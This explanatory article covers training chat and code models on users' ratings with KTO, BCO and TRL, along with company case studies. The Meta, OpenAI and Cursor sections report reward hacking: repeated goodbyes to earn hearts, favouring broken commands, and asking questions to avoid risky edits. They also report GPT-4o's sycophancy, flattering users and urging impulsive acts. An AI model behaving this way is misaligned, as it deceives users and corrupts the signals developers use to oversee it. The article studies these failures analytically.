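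Small steps mostly add noise to how strongly the model learns from each answer, without changing the direction of the push. Suppose the implicit rewards of the mismatched combinations have a standard deviation of 8. The standard error of their average is then 5.7 with two examples and 2.8 with eight. For an answer whose scaled distance from the true reference point is 2, KTO's push is 0.105, out of a maximum of 0.25. If the estimate of the reference point is off by one standard error in either direction, the push ranges from 0.066 to 0.155 with two examples, and from 0.084 to 0.129 with eight.

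By default, the trainer processes 8 examples per GPU and doesn't accumulate gradients. On one GPU, the effective batch size is therefore 8, half of Hugging Face's recommended minimum. Accumulating gradients over two steps would raise it to 16. On eight GPUs, the same settings give an effective batch size of 64 but an eighth as many updates. With 5,000 ratings and the default three passes through the data, the model gets about 235 updates instead of 1,875, so settings that worked on one GPU may undertrain a model on eight.

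### Training without a reference-point estimate

TRL has a second loss for unpaired data, `apo_zero_unpaired`, which works like KTO but fixes the reference point at 0 instead of estimating it. A desirable answer therefore counts as a gain if the policy makes it more likely than the reference model does. With no reference point to estimate, developers can process examples in random order and one at a time.

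Hugging Face recommends this loss when the desirable answers are better than what the model normally writes. Thumbs-up answers from the current model probably meet this condition, since users picked them from its output. But if the log comes from an older, weaker model, even its best answers may be worse than the new model's typical ones, and training on them would make the new model write more like the old one.

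For paired answers, TRL also has a loss for models whose answers are already better than the winning ones, according to release notes on NewReleases, a site that tracks software updates. The KTO trainer has no equivalent. Developers with old ratings can drop the thumbs-up answers that are worse than what the new model would write, or collect fresh ratings on the new model's answers to the same prompts.

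The KTO paper includes one experiment relevant to this choice. Removing the reference point lowered the trained model's score from 53.5 to 49.5 on a school mathematics test and from 52.6 to 49.0 on reasoning puzzles. Scores on exam questions and programming barely changed. These are single runs, and the mathematics test probably used only 200 problems, so the reference point may help less than the four-point drop suggests.

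TRL can also update the reference model during training. With this option on, the trainer blends the policy into the reference model every 512 steps, with a weight of 0.6 on the policy. This makes the two models more alike, so implicit rewards shrink towards 0. Answers that KTO had almost stopped training on then strongly affect training again, including mislabelled ones that had little effect on the flat part of the curve. The option is off by default, and leaving it off is safer when the log is noisy.

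### Logs with only one label

Hugging Face says that a KTO dataset should in theory contain both labels. It adds that some users have succeeded with only desirable or only undesirable answers, but it doesn't name these users or describe their models and results, so the remark shows little more than that training can finish without an obvious failure.

With only desirable answers, KTO resembles supervised fine-tuning, except that the push on each answer fades once the model has learned it. With only undesirable answers, the model learns what to avoid but gets no examples of what to write instead, so the probability taken from bad answers can move to any other text, including nonsense. Hugging Face recommends a conservative learning rate in that case. Adding some desirable answers, even from another source, is a better solution, because training in Guo and colleagues' experiments became much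 more fragile when few desirable answers remained.

### Two different recommendations for the learning rate

The KTO paper and TRL's documentation recommend different learning rates. The table shows them in millionths, so 5 means 5e-6.

| Setting | KTO paper | TRL |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate when $\beta$ is 0.1 | start at 5 | at most 1 for most models |
| Learning rate in general | adjust as needed | 0.5 to 5 |
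| Effective batch size | 8 to 128 | 16 to 128 |
| Total weight on desirable answers, relative to undesirable | 1 to 1.5 | 1 to 1.33 |

With the usual $\beta$ of 0.1, the paper's starting learning rate is five times TRL's limit. Hugging Face advises lowering the learning rate along with $\beta$, but the paper's recommended settings for UltraFeedback keep it at $5 \times 10^{-6}$ for $\beta$ values ranging from 0.05 to 0.5.

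Hugging Face's rule may exist because a lower $\beta$ widens KTO's curve, which lets the policy move farther from the reference model before the gradient shrinks. A high learning rate could then move it too far. The effect of $\beta$ on gradient size is a less likely reason, because AdamW, the optimizer both sources use, adjusts its steps to the typical gradient size.

Neither the paper nor Hugging Face has shown that its value is best for a log of users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The paper's settings come from searches on UltraFeedback, with an effective batch size of 32 and looser limits on the size of the gradient than TRL's defaults. Hugging Face gives no experiments to support its limit. Its recommendations have been in the documentation since at least version 0.15.0, released in February 2025, even though a developer has since rewritten much of the trainer. The documentation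 for that version also gave two different default learning rates, one millionth in the code and 0.5 in the description of the setting.

Developers who can train twice should try learning rates of both 1 and 5 millionths and compare the models on prompts kept out of training. If they can train only once, TRL's lower rate is less likely to damage the model, but it may change the model so little that KTO appears not to work. For small datasets, Hugging Face recommends more passes through the data instead of a learning rate above its range.

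The trainer's logs help tell these cases apart. Hugging Face suggests watching the reward margin, the average implicit reward of the desirable answers minus that of the undesirable ones, and takes a rising margin as a sign of improvement. But the margin can rise while the model gets worse. If both averages start at 0, and the desirable one falls to −1 and the undesirable one to −3, the margin grows to 2 even though the model has become less likely to give the answers people liked. Ethayarajh and colleagues describe a fall in both rewards as a sign that the learning rate is too high, so it helps to check the two averages separately.

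In a log of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the two averages also come from different prompts. If most thumbs-down ratings are on code, the margin between them can grow without the model learning to prefer good code to bad.

### Weights for an unbalanced log

The last row of the table above gives each source's range for the ratio between the total weights on the two labels. With $n_D$ desirable and $n_U$ undesirable answers, that ratio is

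$$\frac{\lambda_D\, n_D}{\lambda_U\, n_U}$$

Suppose a log contains 1,000 thumbs-up and 4,000 thumbs-down answers. With $\lambda_U$ at 1, the paper's range for $\lambda_D$ is 4 to 6 and Hugging Face's is 4 to 5.33, a small difference. Leaving both weights at their default of 1 would be a mistake, because the thumbs-down answers would count four times as much in total as the thumbs-up answers.

The weights also determine what share of thumbs-up ratings a kind of answer needs before KTO makes it likelier overall:

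| $\lambda_D$ (with $\lambda_U$ = 1) | Desirable total ÷ undesirable total | Thumbs-up share needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (default) | 0.25 | 50% |
| 4 | 1 | 20% |
| 5.33 | 1.33 | 16% |
| 6 | 1.5 | 14% |

In this log, the average answer gets a thumbs-up from 20% of its raters. With the default weights, training would push the model away from any kind of answer that fewer than half of raters liked, which could be nearly everything it writes. Setting $\lambda_D$ to 4 lowers that threshold from 50% to 20%, the same as the log's average.

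The same rule is stricter for a popular product. With 4,000 thumbs-up and 1,000 thumbs-down, Hugging Face's range puts $\lambda_U$ between 3 and 4. Training then makes a kind of answer more likely only if more than 75% to 80% of its ratings are thumbs-up, so it discourages answers that 70% of raters liked. This makes sense if the goal is to improve on a good model, but a lower $\lambda_U$ is better for a developer who only wants to remove bad answers.

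Weights can't help when a batch contains only one label. If 20% of the answers are desirable and each update uses 8 answers, about one update in six sees no desirable answer and only pushes probabilities down. With 32 answers per update, this happens less than once in a thousand updates. A larger effective batch is especially useful for unbalanced logs.

Developers who give extreme scores more weight should use the total weights in the formula instead of the number of answers. TRL doesn't support weights for individual examples, so some developers will instead repeat the records they consider important, and each copy counts towards $n_D$ or $n_U$.

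The BCO trainer's settings don't include label weights. To get the same effect there, a developer would have to repeat or drop records.

### The BCO trainer's option for mismatched prompts

Jung and colleagues designed BCO's reweighting of thumbs-down prompts for logs from deployed products, but it is optional in TRL. Developers have to supply an embedding model to use it, and the trainer then fits a classifier on a sample of prompts, 1,024 by default. Hugging Face recommends the option when the prompts for the two labels differ a lot.

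TRL also limits the weights, by default to between 0.5 and 10. In the earlier example of a model that writes well and codes badly, the formula gave thumbs-down answers a weight of 2.67 for writing and 0.29 for coding. TRL keeps the first and raises the second to 0.5, so the 700 coding complaints count as 350 instead of 200. Coding then makes up 30% of the weighted thumbs-down answers, down from 70% without reweighting but still above its 20% share of the thumbs-up answers.

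These limits may be a good compromise. The upper limit keeps a few answers from dominating training when the classifier is very confident. It reduces the weights of 49 and 99 in the earlier example to 10. The lower limit keeps at least half of every complaint's influence, which matters if the complaints are about the tasks where the model most needs to improve. But when the thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels come from almost entirely different kinds of prompts, the lower limit also preserves the problem that the reweighting was meant to solve. In the earlier example with ShareGPT and FLAN prompts, the correct weight for a thumbs-down answer from FLAN was 1/7, but TRL's minimum is 1/2. Developers can change both limits.

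### KTO's and BCO's changing status in TRL

TRL separates its stable trainers from experimental ones, which may change or disappear in any release without notice. Both KTO and BCO have been experimental at some point. TRL added KTO in version 0.8.0, released on March 19, 2024, according to the release history in *trl 1.0.0* (von Werra, 2026). It added BCO in June 2024 as an extra loss inside the KTO trainer (NewReleases, *pypi trl 0.9.3*) and later made it a separate trainer.

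According to Hugging Face's *Releases*, BCO moved to the experimental group in version 0.25.0, released on November 5, 2025, and KTO moved in version 0.26.0, released on December 9. According to the documentation for version 1.5.1, however, KTO moved in version 1.0, released on March 30, 2026. Both accounts may be right, since version 0.26.0 also added warnings for trainers that had moved, and the old way of loading KTO probably kept working until 1.0.

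When Hugging Face announced version 1.0 in *TRL v1.0*, its list of stable trainers included DPO and reward modelling but not KTO. It explained that a trainer's status depends on how much people use it relative to the work of maintaining it. KTO may therefore have been labelled experimental because few people were using it or because its code was awkward to maintain, so the label doesn't mean that it trains worse models.

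Later releases fit the second explanation. In *KTO Trainer* for version 1.5.1, Hugging Face called KTO's return to the stable group a high-priority task and planned to restructure the code to match the other main trainers. By version 1.11.0, KTO was back among the main trainers listed in Hugging Face's *TRL*, with its own command for starting a training run. BCO was still experimental in version 1.12.0, so anyone who trains with it should record the exact version and keep using it until the project is finished.

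### Bugs in the KTO trainer

The version number also matters for interpreting older experiments, because successive releases fixed bugs in the KTO trainer. NewReleases' *New Trainer*, the notes for the release that introduced the trainer, lists corrections to the KTO implementation, tokenization and metrics that came out as undefined numbers. Kawin Ethayarajh, the KTO paper's first author, contributed several of them. About three weeks later, NewReleases' *ORPO Trainer & Vision LLMs support for SFTTrainer, KTO fixes* listed more, including fixes for how the trainer interleaved examples, its reported metrics and runs that hung. According to Safety CLI, developers fixed the handling of empty prompts and another faulty metric later in 2024. Version 0.26.0 fixed a crash with models that have large vocabularies.

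Of these bugs, errors in tokenization or in the order of examples are the most serious, because training finishes normally on data that differs from what the developer intended. Crashes and hanging runs waste time, but developers notice them at once. A faulty metric doesn't damage the trained model, though it can lead people to stop a good run or continue a bad one. The release notes don't report how much any of these bugs changed the trained models. A comparison of KTO and DPO from spring 2024 that used TRL could therefore understate KTO's performance, and someone would have to rerun it to find out by how much.

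### HALOs and other libraries

Ethayarajh and colleagues published their code under the name HALOs, short for human-aware loss functions. Unlike TRL's KTO trainer, HALOs can turn scores into labels. The threshold can be a fixed value set by the developer, or the mean or median score.

A fixed threshold suits scores with a definite meaning, such as a scale on which 4 means a good answer. The mean and the median are more useful for a reward model's scores, which may have no natural dividing line between good and bad. But both change with the data. If the model improves and the mean rises from 3.1 to 4.2, the label for answers that score 4 changes from desirable to undesirable, though they are no worse than before.

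The median is also risky with whole-number scores because many answers can be tied with it. In the earlier log of eight answers, the median is 3. Three answers score above it and two equal it, so the label of those two depends on how the program treats ties. In a log where 60% of the ratings are 5 out of 5, the median is 5, so a rule that requires a score above the median would label every answer undesirable. Developers should count the labels after any automatic conversion and before training.

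Other training tools offer KTO too. Axolotl builds on TRL, so its users also depend on the installed TRL version for defaults and bug fixes. LLaMA-Factory and OpenRLHF have included KTO trainers, and LLaMA-Factory uses a true-or-false tag for each answer, much like TRL's label. Setting names and default values can differ between libraries, so a learning rate or a pair of weights may not carry over.

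Before training on a whole log, developers using any of these libraries can load ten rated answers, including a very long one and one with an empty prompt, and print the text and labels that the program passes to the model. This would reveal any truncated answers, reversed labels or pairs that the program had split.

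## Company reports of training on users' ratings

A few companies have trained models on feedback from their own users and published the results. Several also tested the trained model on live users. But companies choose what to publish, and they tend to leave out details that others would need to repeat the work.

### Meta's heart reactions

Before choosing hearts as their training signal, Han and colleagues checked whether new users' first-day reactions to Meta's chatbot were related to whether they were still active 8 to 14 days later. When the share of a person's first-day answers with a heart was 10 percentage points higher, the odds of staying were 8% higher. For thumbs-up the odds were 5% higher, and for thumbs-down 7% lower. These differences are small. If 30% of users normally stay, 8% higher odds mean that 31.6% do. People who enjoy talking to chatbots may be more likely both to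 press hearts and to come back, so the analysis doesn't show that earning more hearts keeps users.

The researchers then collected a million answers and labelled each 1 if it had a heart and 0 if it didn't. A random million would contain only about 1,000 hearts, so they oversampled answers with hearts until they made up 10% of the data. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to predict the label from the answer and up to ten turns of conversation. On conversations from after the training data ended, the model scored an answer with a heart above one without a heart about 85% of the time.

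Even if unmarked answers are labelled 0, a reward model can still learn to rank answers by how likely users are to like them, though users surely liked many of the unmarked ones. Suppose users add a heart to one in 500 of the answers they like, whatever the topic. The chance of a heart is then the chance that the user likes the answer, divided by 500, so both chances rank answers in the same order.

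The ranking goes wrong when users' habit of adding hearts varies between kinds of conversation, and Han and colleagues found that it does. Hearts are concentrated in companionship, recommendations and personal writing, and people often use them to close a conversation warmly. If users add a heart to one in 300 of the comforting replies they like, but only one in 5,000 of the tax answers they like, a comforting reply that a tenth of users like scores higher than a tax answer that everybody likes.

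A chatbot can't choose which questions users ask, but training can make its answers to tax questions sound more like comforting replies. Han and colleagues also found that their reward model was poor at telling correct answers from incorrect ones and sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals. Filtering the training data barely reduced the refusal problem, so they relied on a separate safety reward to counteract it.

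KTO with balanced label weights would use the same labels more directly. It would make both the well-liked and the bad tax answers less likely, because users give even the well-liked ones hearts less often than average.

In a side experiment, Han and colleagues measured how much accuracy a reward model loses when it learns from single answers instead of pairs. They took Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons, kept one random answer from each pair, and labelled it 1 if people had preferred it and 0 if they hadn't. The resulting model was about 3% less accurate at picking preferred answers than one trained on the full pairs, and the gap became marginal beyond 100,000 samples. That is encouraging for thumbs data, but people had judged every answer in these comparisons, so the experiment didn't test the effect of counting a missing rating as disapproval.

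### How well hearts worked as a reward

Han and colleagues first used the reward model to predict the results of live tests. They had ten successive versions of the chatbot's model answer the same 10,000 prompts, then compared each version's average reward-model score with the change in heart rate when that version went live. The correlation was 0.95. With only ten versions, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.80 to 0.99, but even the low end is a strong correlation. Nobody had trained these versions to earn hearts, though, and a score that predicts well can stop doing so once models are trained to raise it.

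They then trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with three rewards. The helpfulness and safety rewards, both trained on annotators' comparisons, had weights of 0.7 and 0.3. The heart reward had a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3. At each step, the model wrote four answers to a prompt and learned from the best of them. Each reward had its own set of prompts.

| Weight on hearts | Hearts in the live test | Helpfulness score | Unsafe answers | Answers containing "bye" |
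|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | 1.53 | 11.4% | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 12.8% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 12.7% | 2.8% |

The reward model's average score had risen by 18% with the smaller weight and by 33% with the larger one, so it predicted the order correctly but somewhat overestimated the size of the gains. A 28% gain means about 1,280 hearts per million answers instead of 1,000.

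The paper's introduction describes gains of up to 28% "while maintaining helpfulness and safety", but the helpfulness score fell by 16% with the larger weight and by between 4% and 5% with the smaller one. Unsafe answers to adversarial prompts also became slightly more common with both weights.

The evidence for the 9.7% gain is weaker than the reported p-value of 0.034 implies. Han and colleagues calculated that value as if each of the million prompts per version were an independent trial. But Meta assigned users, not prompts, to the versions, and one person's prompts are not independent, because some people press hearts often and others never do. If this raised the variance of the estimate by even 17%, the 9.7% gain would not be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The 28% gain would remain significant until the variance was about nine times as large.

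The rise in "bye" is the clearest sign of reward hacking. In the training data, messages containing the word were twice as likely as average to get a heart. The model with the larger weight sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user who typed gibberish, and both heart-trained models asked only about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. If goodbyes kept getting hearts at twice the usual rate, the extra ones would account for only about 7% of the 28% increase. Most of the rest probably comes from tone, since the answers became more cheerful and the gains were largest in role-play, relationship support and companionship.

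Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because they correlated with user retention, but they don't report whether users of the heart-trained models stayed longer. A chatbot that ends conversations early could earn more hearts and still lose users. Han and colleagues suggest rewarding hearts only for answers that already score high on helpfulness, which should allow the chatbot to say goodbye at the end of a conversation but not in the middle.

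### OpenAI's GPT-4o update

Meta saw the side effects of its heart reward in a test, but OpenAI released an update trained with a thumbs-based reward to all ChatGPT users. It finished rolling out the update, a new version of GPT-4o, on April 25, 2025, and had to withdraw it within days. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive acts, behaviour that researchers call sycophancy.

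According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. It also changed how the model used its memory of earlier chats and used fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Adding a new reward can weaken an old one even if the old one's weight stays the same. OpenAI hasn't published its reward weights, but Meta has. In Meta's baseline, helpfulness had a weight of 0.7 out of a total of 1.0. Adding a reward for heart reactions with a weight of 0.3 raised the total to 1.3, so helpfulness's share fell from 70% to 54%.

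Before the launch, OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in a live test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style than about sycophancy. No evaluation in the release process measured sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' approval and launched the model, which it later called the wrong decision. By Sunday, April 27, the problem was clear. The company changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

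The live test was a poor safeguard because its measures included thumbs ratings. If users reward agreement, a model trained on their ratings will also win a test that counts those ratings. Meta's live test had the same weakness because it counted hearts, but Han and colleagues also measured helpfulness and safety separately.

The episode makes it more plausible that training on thumbs causes sycophancy, but doesn't prove it. OpenAI says only that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and "likely" amplified the shift, and it calls its account an early assessment. It doesn't describe an otherwise identical run without the thumbs signal. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blames a focus on short-term feedback, but also presents thumbs data as a regular part of how it shapes its models. If so, the April signal added to an existing use of ratings, and earlier updates had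 used them without a comparable failure. Other evidence is consistent with OpenAI's explanation. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), for example, training on thumbs from simulated users led to manipulative answers.

OpenAI promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight and to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when the live test looks good. It also planned an early testing phase for volunteers. The two statements don't explain how OpenAI converted thumbs into rewards, how it treated answers without a rating, or how much weight it gave the ratings. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published these details since.

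### Cursor's accepted and rejected suggestions

Cursor, a code editor, suggests a programmer's next edit, which the programmer can accept by pressing the Tab key. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, a September 2025 post by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, explains how the company trains on these decisions. They have an advantage over thumbs ratings because every suggestion shown gets a label, as the programmer either accepts it or doesn't. Labels are missing only for suggestions that the model never showed.

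Showing nothing is therefore one of the model's options, and it has a reward of 0. In the example that Jackson and colleagues give, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75 and a rejected one −0.25. If the programmer accepts with probability $p$, the average reward for showing the suggestion is

$$0.75\,p - 0.25\,(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

This is above 0 when $p$ is more than 25%, so a model that maximises the reward shows a suggestion when $p$ is above that cut-off. For any other cut-off $t$, the reward would be $1-t$ for accepted suggestions and $-t$ for rejected ones. A cut-off of 40% would need rewards of 0.6 and −0.4.

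In KTO, weighting desirable answers at 0.75 and undesirable ones at 0.25 would set the same 25% cut-off. KTO can make a poor answer less likely, but it has no option with a value of 0, so it doesn't teach the model when to stay silent.

The 25% in the example may not be Cursor's real cut-off. Cursor hasn't published its actual reward, which also accounts for the size of a suggestion and the chance to show more suggestions elsewhere in the code.

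The new model made 21% fewer suggestions than the old one, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate, so the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). If programmers had accepted 30 of 100 suggestions from the old model, they would accept about 30 of 79 from the new one and reject 49 instead of 70. The training mostly taught the model to hold back suggestions that people would have rejected. That is useful, but these figures aren't evidence that the suggestions got better.

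Cursor's method also needs fresh data, because the update formula holds only if the suggestions came from the current version of the model. So the company releases a new version, records which suggestions programmers accept, trains on that data, and repeats. Each round takes 1.5 to 2 hours. Cursor can do this because it gets over 400 million requests a day. A company with a few thousand ratings from last year would need a method that learns from a fixed log, such as KTO, BCO or a reward model.

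By March 2026, Cursor was using a similar approach for Composer, an agent that edits files and runs commands. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes a system that turns users' responses into rewards and can release a new version every five hours. In live tests, the share of the agent's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. The post gives no margin of error or number of users. Composer also responded 10.3% faster, which may account for some of the drop in dissatisfied messages.

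The post is most useful for its two examples of reward hacking, because both concern missing labels. Cursor originally discarded examples in which the agent issued a broken command, so a broken command could never earn a negative reward. Training therefore favoured broken commands on tasks the agent would probably have failed. Cursor fixed this by counting broken commands as negative examples. In the second example, part of the reward came from the edits the agent made, so the agent avoided risky edits by asking clarifying questions. The share of responses with edits fell sharply before Cursor changed the reward.

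Meta's training halved the number of follow-up questions, while Cursor's made questions too common. In both cases the reward treated questions differently from answers that users could judge, which changed how often the model asked questions. Leaving out unrated answers therefore affects what a model learns, as does labelling them 0.

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is harder with real users, who want to get things done and complain when they can't. This is plausible for code, because a programmer soon finds out whether it runs, but less convincing for personal advice. OpenAI's test users liked the sycophantic model, and users of Claude gave above-average ratings to conversations that seemed to have left them with false beliefs.

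### Star ratings and searches at eBay

eBay is the online shop whose star ratings had proved too unreliable to learn from. Its researchers also compared these ratings with shoppers' behaviour on the same site. The company's website translated product titles from English to Spanish and let shoppers rate each translation with one to five stars. Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues (2018), in *Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?*, collected ratings of 69,412 titles.

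The ratings had little to do with translation quality. Three bilingual experts rescored 1,000 of the titles, and their average scores didn't correlate with the shoppers' ratings (−0.05). The experts didn't agree much with each other (a kappa of 0.12). Shoppers gave one star to the title for a packet of bean seeds, and the experts gave it 4.66. The shoppers may have been rating the product, the picture or the seller, and nobody had told them what the stars meant.

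Kreutzer and colleagues then trained a translation model on the log in several ways. The table gives the BLEU scores.

| Training data | BLEU |
|---|---|
| None (the starting model) | 28.38 |
| Logged translations, with the stars as rewards | 28.19 |
| Logged translations, with the stars shuffled at random | 28.19 |
| Only the translations with five stars, as good examples | 34.35 |
| A random selection of the same size, as good examples | 34.16 |
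| All the logged translations, as good examples | 34.47 |

Using the real star ratings as rewards worked no better than using shuffled ones. Training on the five-star translations improved the model, but training on a random selection improved it about as much, because the starting model had never seen product titles and any titles helped. A developer who trains on thumbs-up answers and sees an improvement can run the same check by training on a random sample of answers from the log.

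The behavioural signal came from search. When a Spanish-speaking shopper typed a query and clicked on a translated title, eBay stored both, and the researchers had 164,065 such records. They assumed that a good translation uses the shopper's own words. If someone searched for *candado bicicleta* (bicycle lock) and clicked a title that called the lock a *cerradura*, training rewarded the word *bicicleta* in that title but not *cerradura*.

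After training with these word-by-word rewards, titles contained 68.1% of the words in shoppers' queries, up from 46.0% for the starting model. Training on all the logged translations without any rewards raised the share to 63.2%, so the feedback added about five points. The feedback hardly changed the BLEU score (34.52 against 34.39).

eBay's search signal worked better than its stars for two reasons that apply elsewhere. It measured something that the translation controlled, and it said which words were good. But it also measured success by the same word matching that it rewarded, and the paper reports no live test, so we don't know whether shoppers found products more easily. The experiments also predate current language models, which already translate product titles far better than the starting model did.

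### KTO on clicks at OPPO

Reports of companies using KTO on their own users' reactions are rare, although Contextual AI, which presented the method, says every company has customer interactions it can mark as desirable, such as a sale, or undesirable, such as no sale. Meta instead trained a reward model, and OpenAI describes its thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as one of several reward signals in reinforcement learning. Jung and colleagues work at Kakao but tested BCO on public datasets with scores from GPT-4 or annotators.

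The clearest exception is OPPO, a phone maker whose assistant Xiaobu has more than 150 million monthly users. Two papers from 2026 describe training with KTO on clicks. In both, the model suggests queries for the user to tap, so the feedback is on short suggestions, not full answers.

*ToolRec* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that suggests what the user could ask next after each of the assistant's replies. The model writes several queries at once, and the whole set is labeled desirable if the user taps any of them and undesirable otherwise. The researchers left DPO out of their comparison because a live log almost never contains two sets for the same conversation.

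For a week in April 2026, OPPO sent 5% of its traffic to each of four versions of the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Luo and colleagues report click rates for all users, and separately for users who had tapped suggestions often or rarely. A judging model checked whether 1,000 suggestions from each version were relevant to the conversation.

| Version | Click rate, all users | Frequent clickers | Rare clickers | Relevant suggestions |
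|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 30.95% | 83.30% | 9.39% | 97.1% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 30.98% | 83.20% | 9.38% | 95.9% |
| KTO | 31.67% | 84.17% | 9.04% | 95.6% |
| KTO with weighted examples | 31.98% | 83.58% | 9.45% | 95.7% |

Plain KTO raised the click rate by about 2% over supervised fine-tuning, which itself had no visible effect. The gain was measured over millions of displayed suggestions, so it is unlikely to be chance. Relevance fell by 1.5 points, but that could be chance because it was measured on 1,000 suggestions per version.

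Training with KTO lowered the click rate among people who rarely tap suggestions and raised it among those who often do. Frequent clickers supply most of the taps, so the examples labeled desirable mostly reflect their tastes. Thumbs data probably have the same problem, since a small group of users gives most of the ratings.

The weighted version is meant to correct for this. If a person taps often, ignoring a suggestion is stronger evidence of the suggestion's quality, so Luo and colleagues raise the weight of that person's undesirable examples by up to 25% and lower the weight of the desirable ones by up to the same amount. They do the reverse for people who rarely tap. TRL's trainer lacks this per-example weighting.

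OPPO also used the weights to encourage suggestions that trigger a function of the phone, such as clearing storage. A tap on one of these counts up to 2.25 times as much as normal, and ignoring one counts for nothing, so the model is never penalized for making them, as with Cursor's discarded commands. The share of these suggestions rose by only 1.44%, perhaps because the reference model kept the policy from changing much. Over many rounds of training, though, a reward without a penalty could produce suggestions that users don't want.

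How much the weights improve the click rate is uncertain. In the April test, weighted KTO's click rate was 1% higher than plain KTO's. In a second test the following week, with 2% of traffic for each version, it was 5.7% higher. Luo and colleagues don't explain why the results differed so much.

### Suggestions before the user has asked anything

*InitGen* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) covers the suggestions that Xiaobu shows when someone opens it. A 1.5-billion-parameter model writes five queries, and later programs filter them and display at most three. Shi and colleagues had to decide what to do with the queries that users never saw.

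They label the five queries as a single answer, which is desirable if the user taps any displayed query and undesirable otherwise. They rejected labels for single queries because a query that nobody saw gives no evidence of users' preferences. People may also ignore a displayed query because of its position or because the one beside it was better. If the filter removed all five, they exclude the set from training, whereas Meta would have labelled it 0.

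Excluding sets that the filter rejects in full leaves the same loophole as Cursor's broken commands, because a model can avoid undesirable labels by producing sets that bad. There is no sign that OPPO's new model learned to do this. Its queries appeared 17.9% more often than the previous model's, with the same filter.

The labels are also very unbalanced. Users tapped 0.95% of the queries that the previous model displayed, so fewer than 3% of the sets could have been labeled desirable. KTO normally needs label weights for such data, but the only weights in the described loss are for users and for confidence. The confidence weight comes from the program that ranks the queries, and it makes the outcome count more when the displayed queries ranked higher, whether or not users tapped.

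The previous model was already in production and had used standard KTO. In the live test, the new model raised the click rate from 0.95% to 1.61% and doubled the number of taps. Much of this had nothing to do with the ratings. The researchers added four changes one at a time, each in its own live test:

| Change | Gain in click rate |
|---|---|
| Location and user profile in the prompt | 11.6% |
| Weights for users' activity | 5.7% |
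| Weights for confidence | 19.6% |
| Daily training on recent data | 20.1% |

Multiplied together, these gains come to 69%, which matches the overall result. The two sets of weights account for a gain of about 26%, and the prompt and daily updates account for the rest. Since every version used KTO, the test shows that KTO can run in a large product, but not that it beat a reward model or plain fine-tuning.

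The daily updates are notable because repeated KTO training has failed elsewhere. In a live experiment in *Retrospective Learning from Interactions* (2024), the model learned over several rounds from people's follow-up messages. One version trained with KTO got worse in the second and third rounds and started to produce invalid commands. The researchers suspect that KTO works poorly with repeated fine-tuning. Shi and colleagues use the original fine-tuned model as the reference model, which may limit how far the policy drifts. They also train only on recent data, so old clicks don't accumulate.

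### When a predictor works better than the raw labels

*From Prompting to Alignment* (2025), a paper on recommending search queries, suggests why companies often use clicks to train a reward model instead of training the language model on them directly. It compared KTO on raw clicks with KTO on click rates predicted by another model. Across three tasks, raw clicks changed the score by −1.9%, −1.5% and +3.4%, while predicted click rates raised it by 50%, 10% and 21%.

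A single click depends on accidents such as whether the user was in a hurry, and a predictor trained on many clicks averages these out. The predictor can also score queries that no user saw, which makes it possible to build the pairs that DPO needs. DPO with predicted click rates did better than KTO with them. However, the policy can learn to exploit the predictor's mistakes, as happened with Meta's goodbyes.

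*Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows* (Borovkov, Rykov and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at the company T-Tech in which a model proposes the next step in a customer support case, such as clicking a button or sending a message, and a human operator accepts or corrects it. Each correction gives the researchers a preference pair, with the operator's action as the preferred one. Preference training on these pairs didn't improve the model, and the researchers ended up using approvals only for a predictor.

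Their analysis of 9,370 rejected proposals suggests a reason. In 37.2% of cases, the rejection reflected an operator's personal preference or an optional step rather than a real mistake in the proposal. Operators accepted between 85% and 92% of proposals to click a control, close a chat or transfer it, but only 51% of proposed messages to customers, where taste matters more.

T-Tech instead used the corrections as examples for supervised fine-tuning. Adding 40,000 of them to 170,000 ordinary records raised accuracy on difficult cases from 14.9% to 25.7% and left accuracy on ordinary cases almost unchanged. The company used the accept-or-reject labels to train a separate model, the critic, which estimates whether an operator would accept a proposed step. The system carries out an important step on its own only if the critic's score is above a threshold, which the company sets so that operators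 would accept, for example, 90% of the steps that pass.

In a live test with about 15,500 customers per group, the time operators spent per customer fell from 227 to 139 seconds, with no significant change in how well they resolved cases. The system handled 45% of sessions without an operator. Much of that gain comes from the fine-tuned model, not the critic, but the design limits the damage from noisy labels. A wrong label in the critic's data may send a case to a human unnecessarily or let a poor step through, but it doesn't change what the model writes.

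## Simulated users who reward bad answers

OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic GPT-4o update, and Meta reported the premature goodbyes that its heart reward produced, but neither company set out to find how badly training on ratings can go wrong. Outside researchers can't test this on a live product because they can't retrain it on its users' ratings. Some tests would be unsafe for anyone to run. For example, to learn whether people reward a chatbot for encouraging a relapse, a company would have to let it encourage real relapses.

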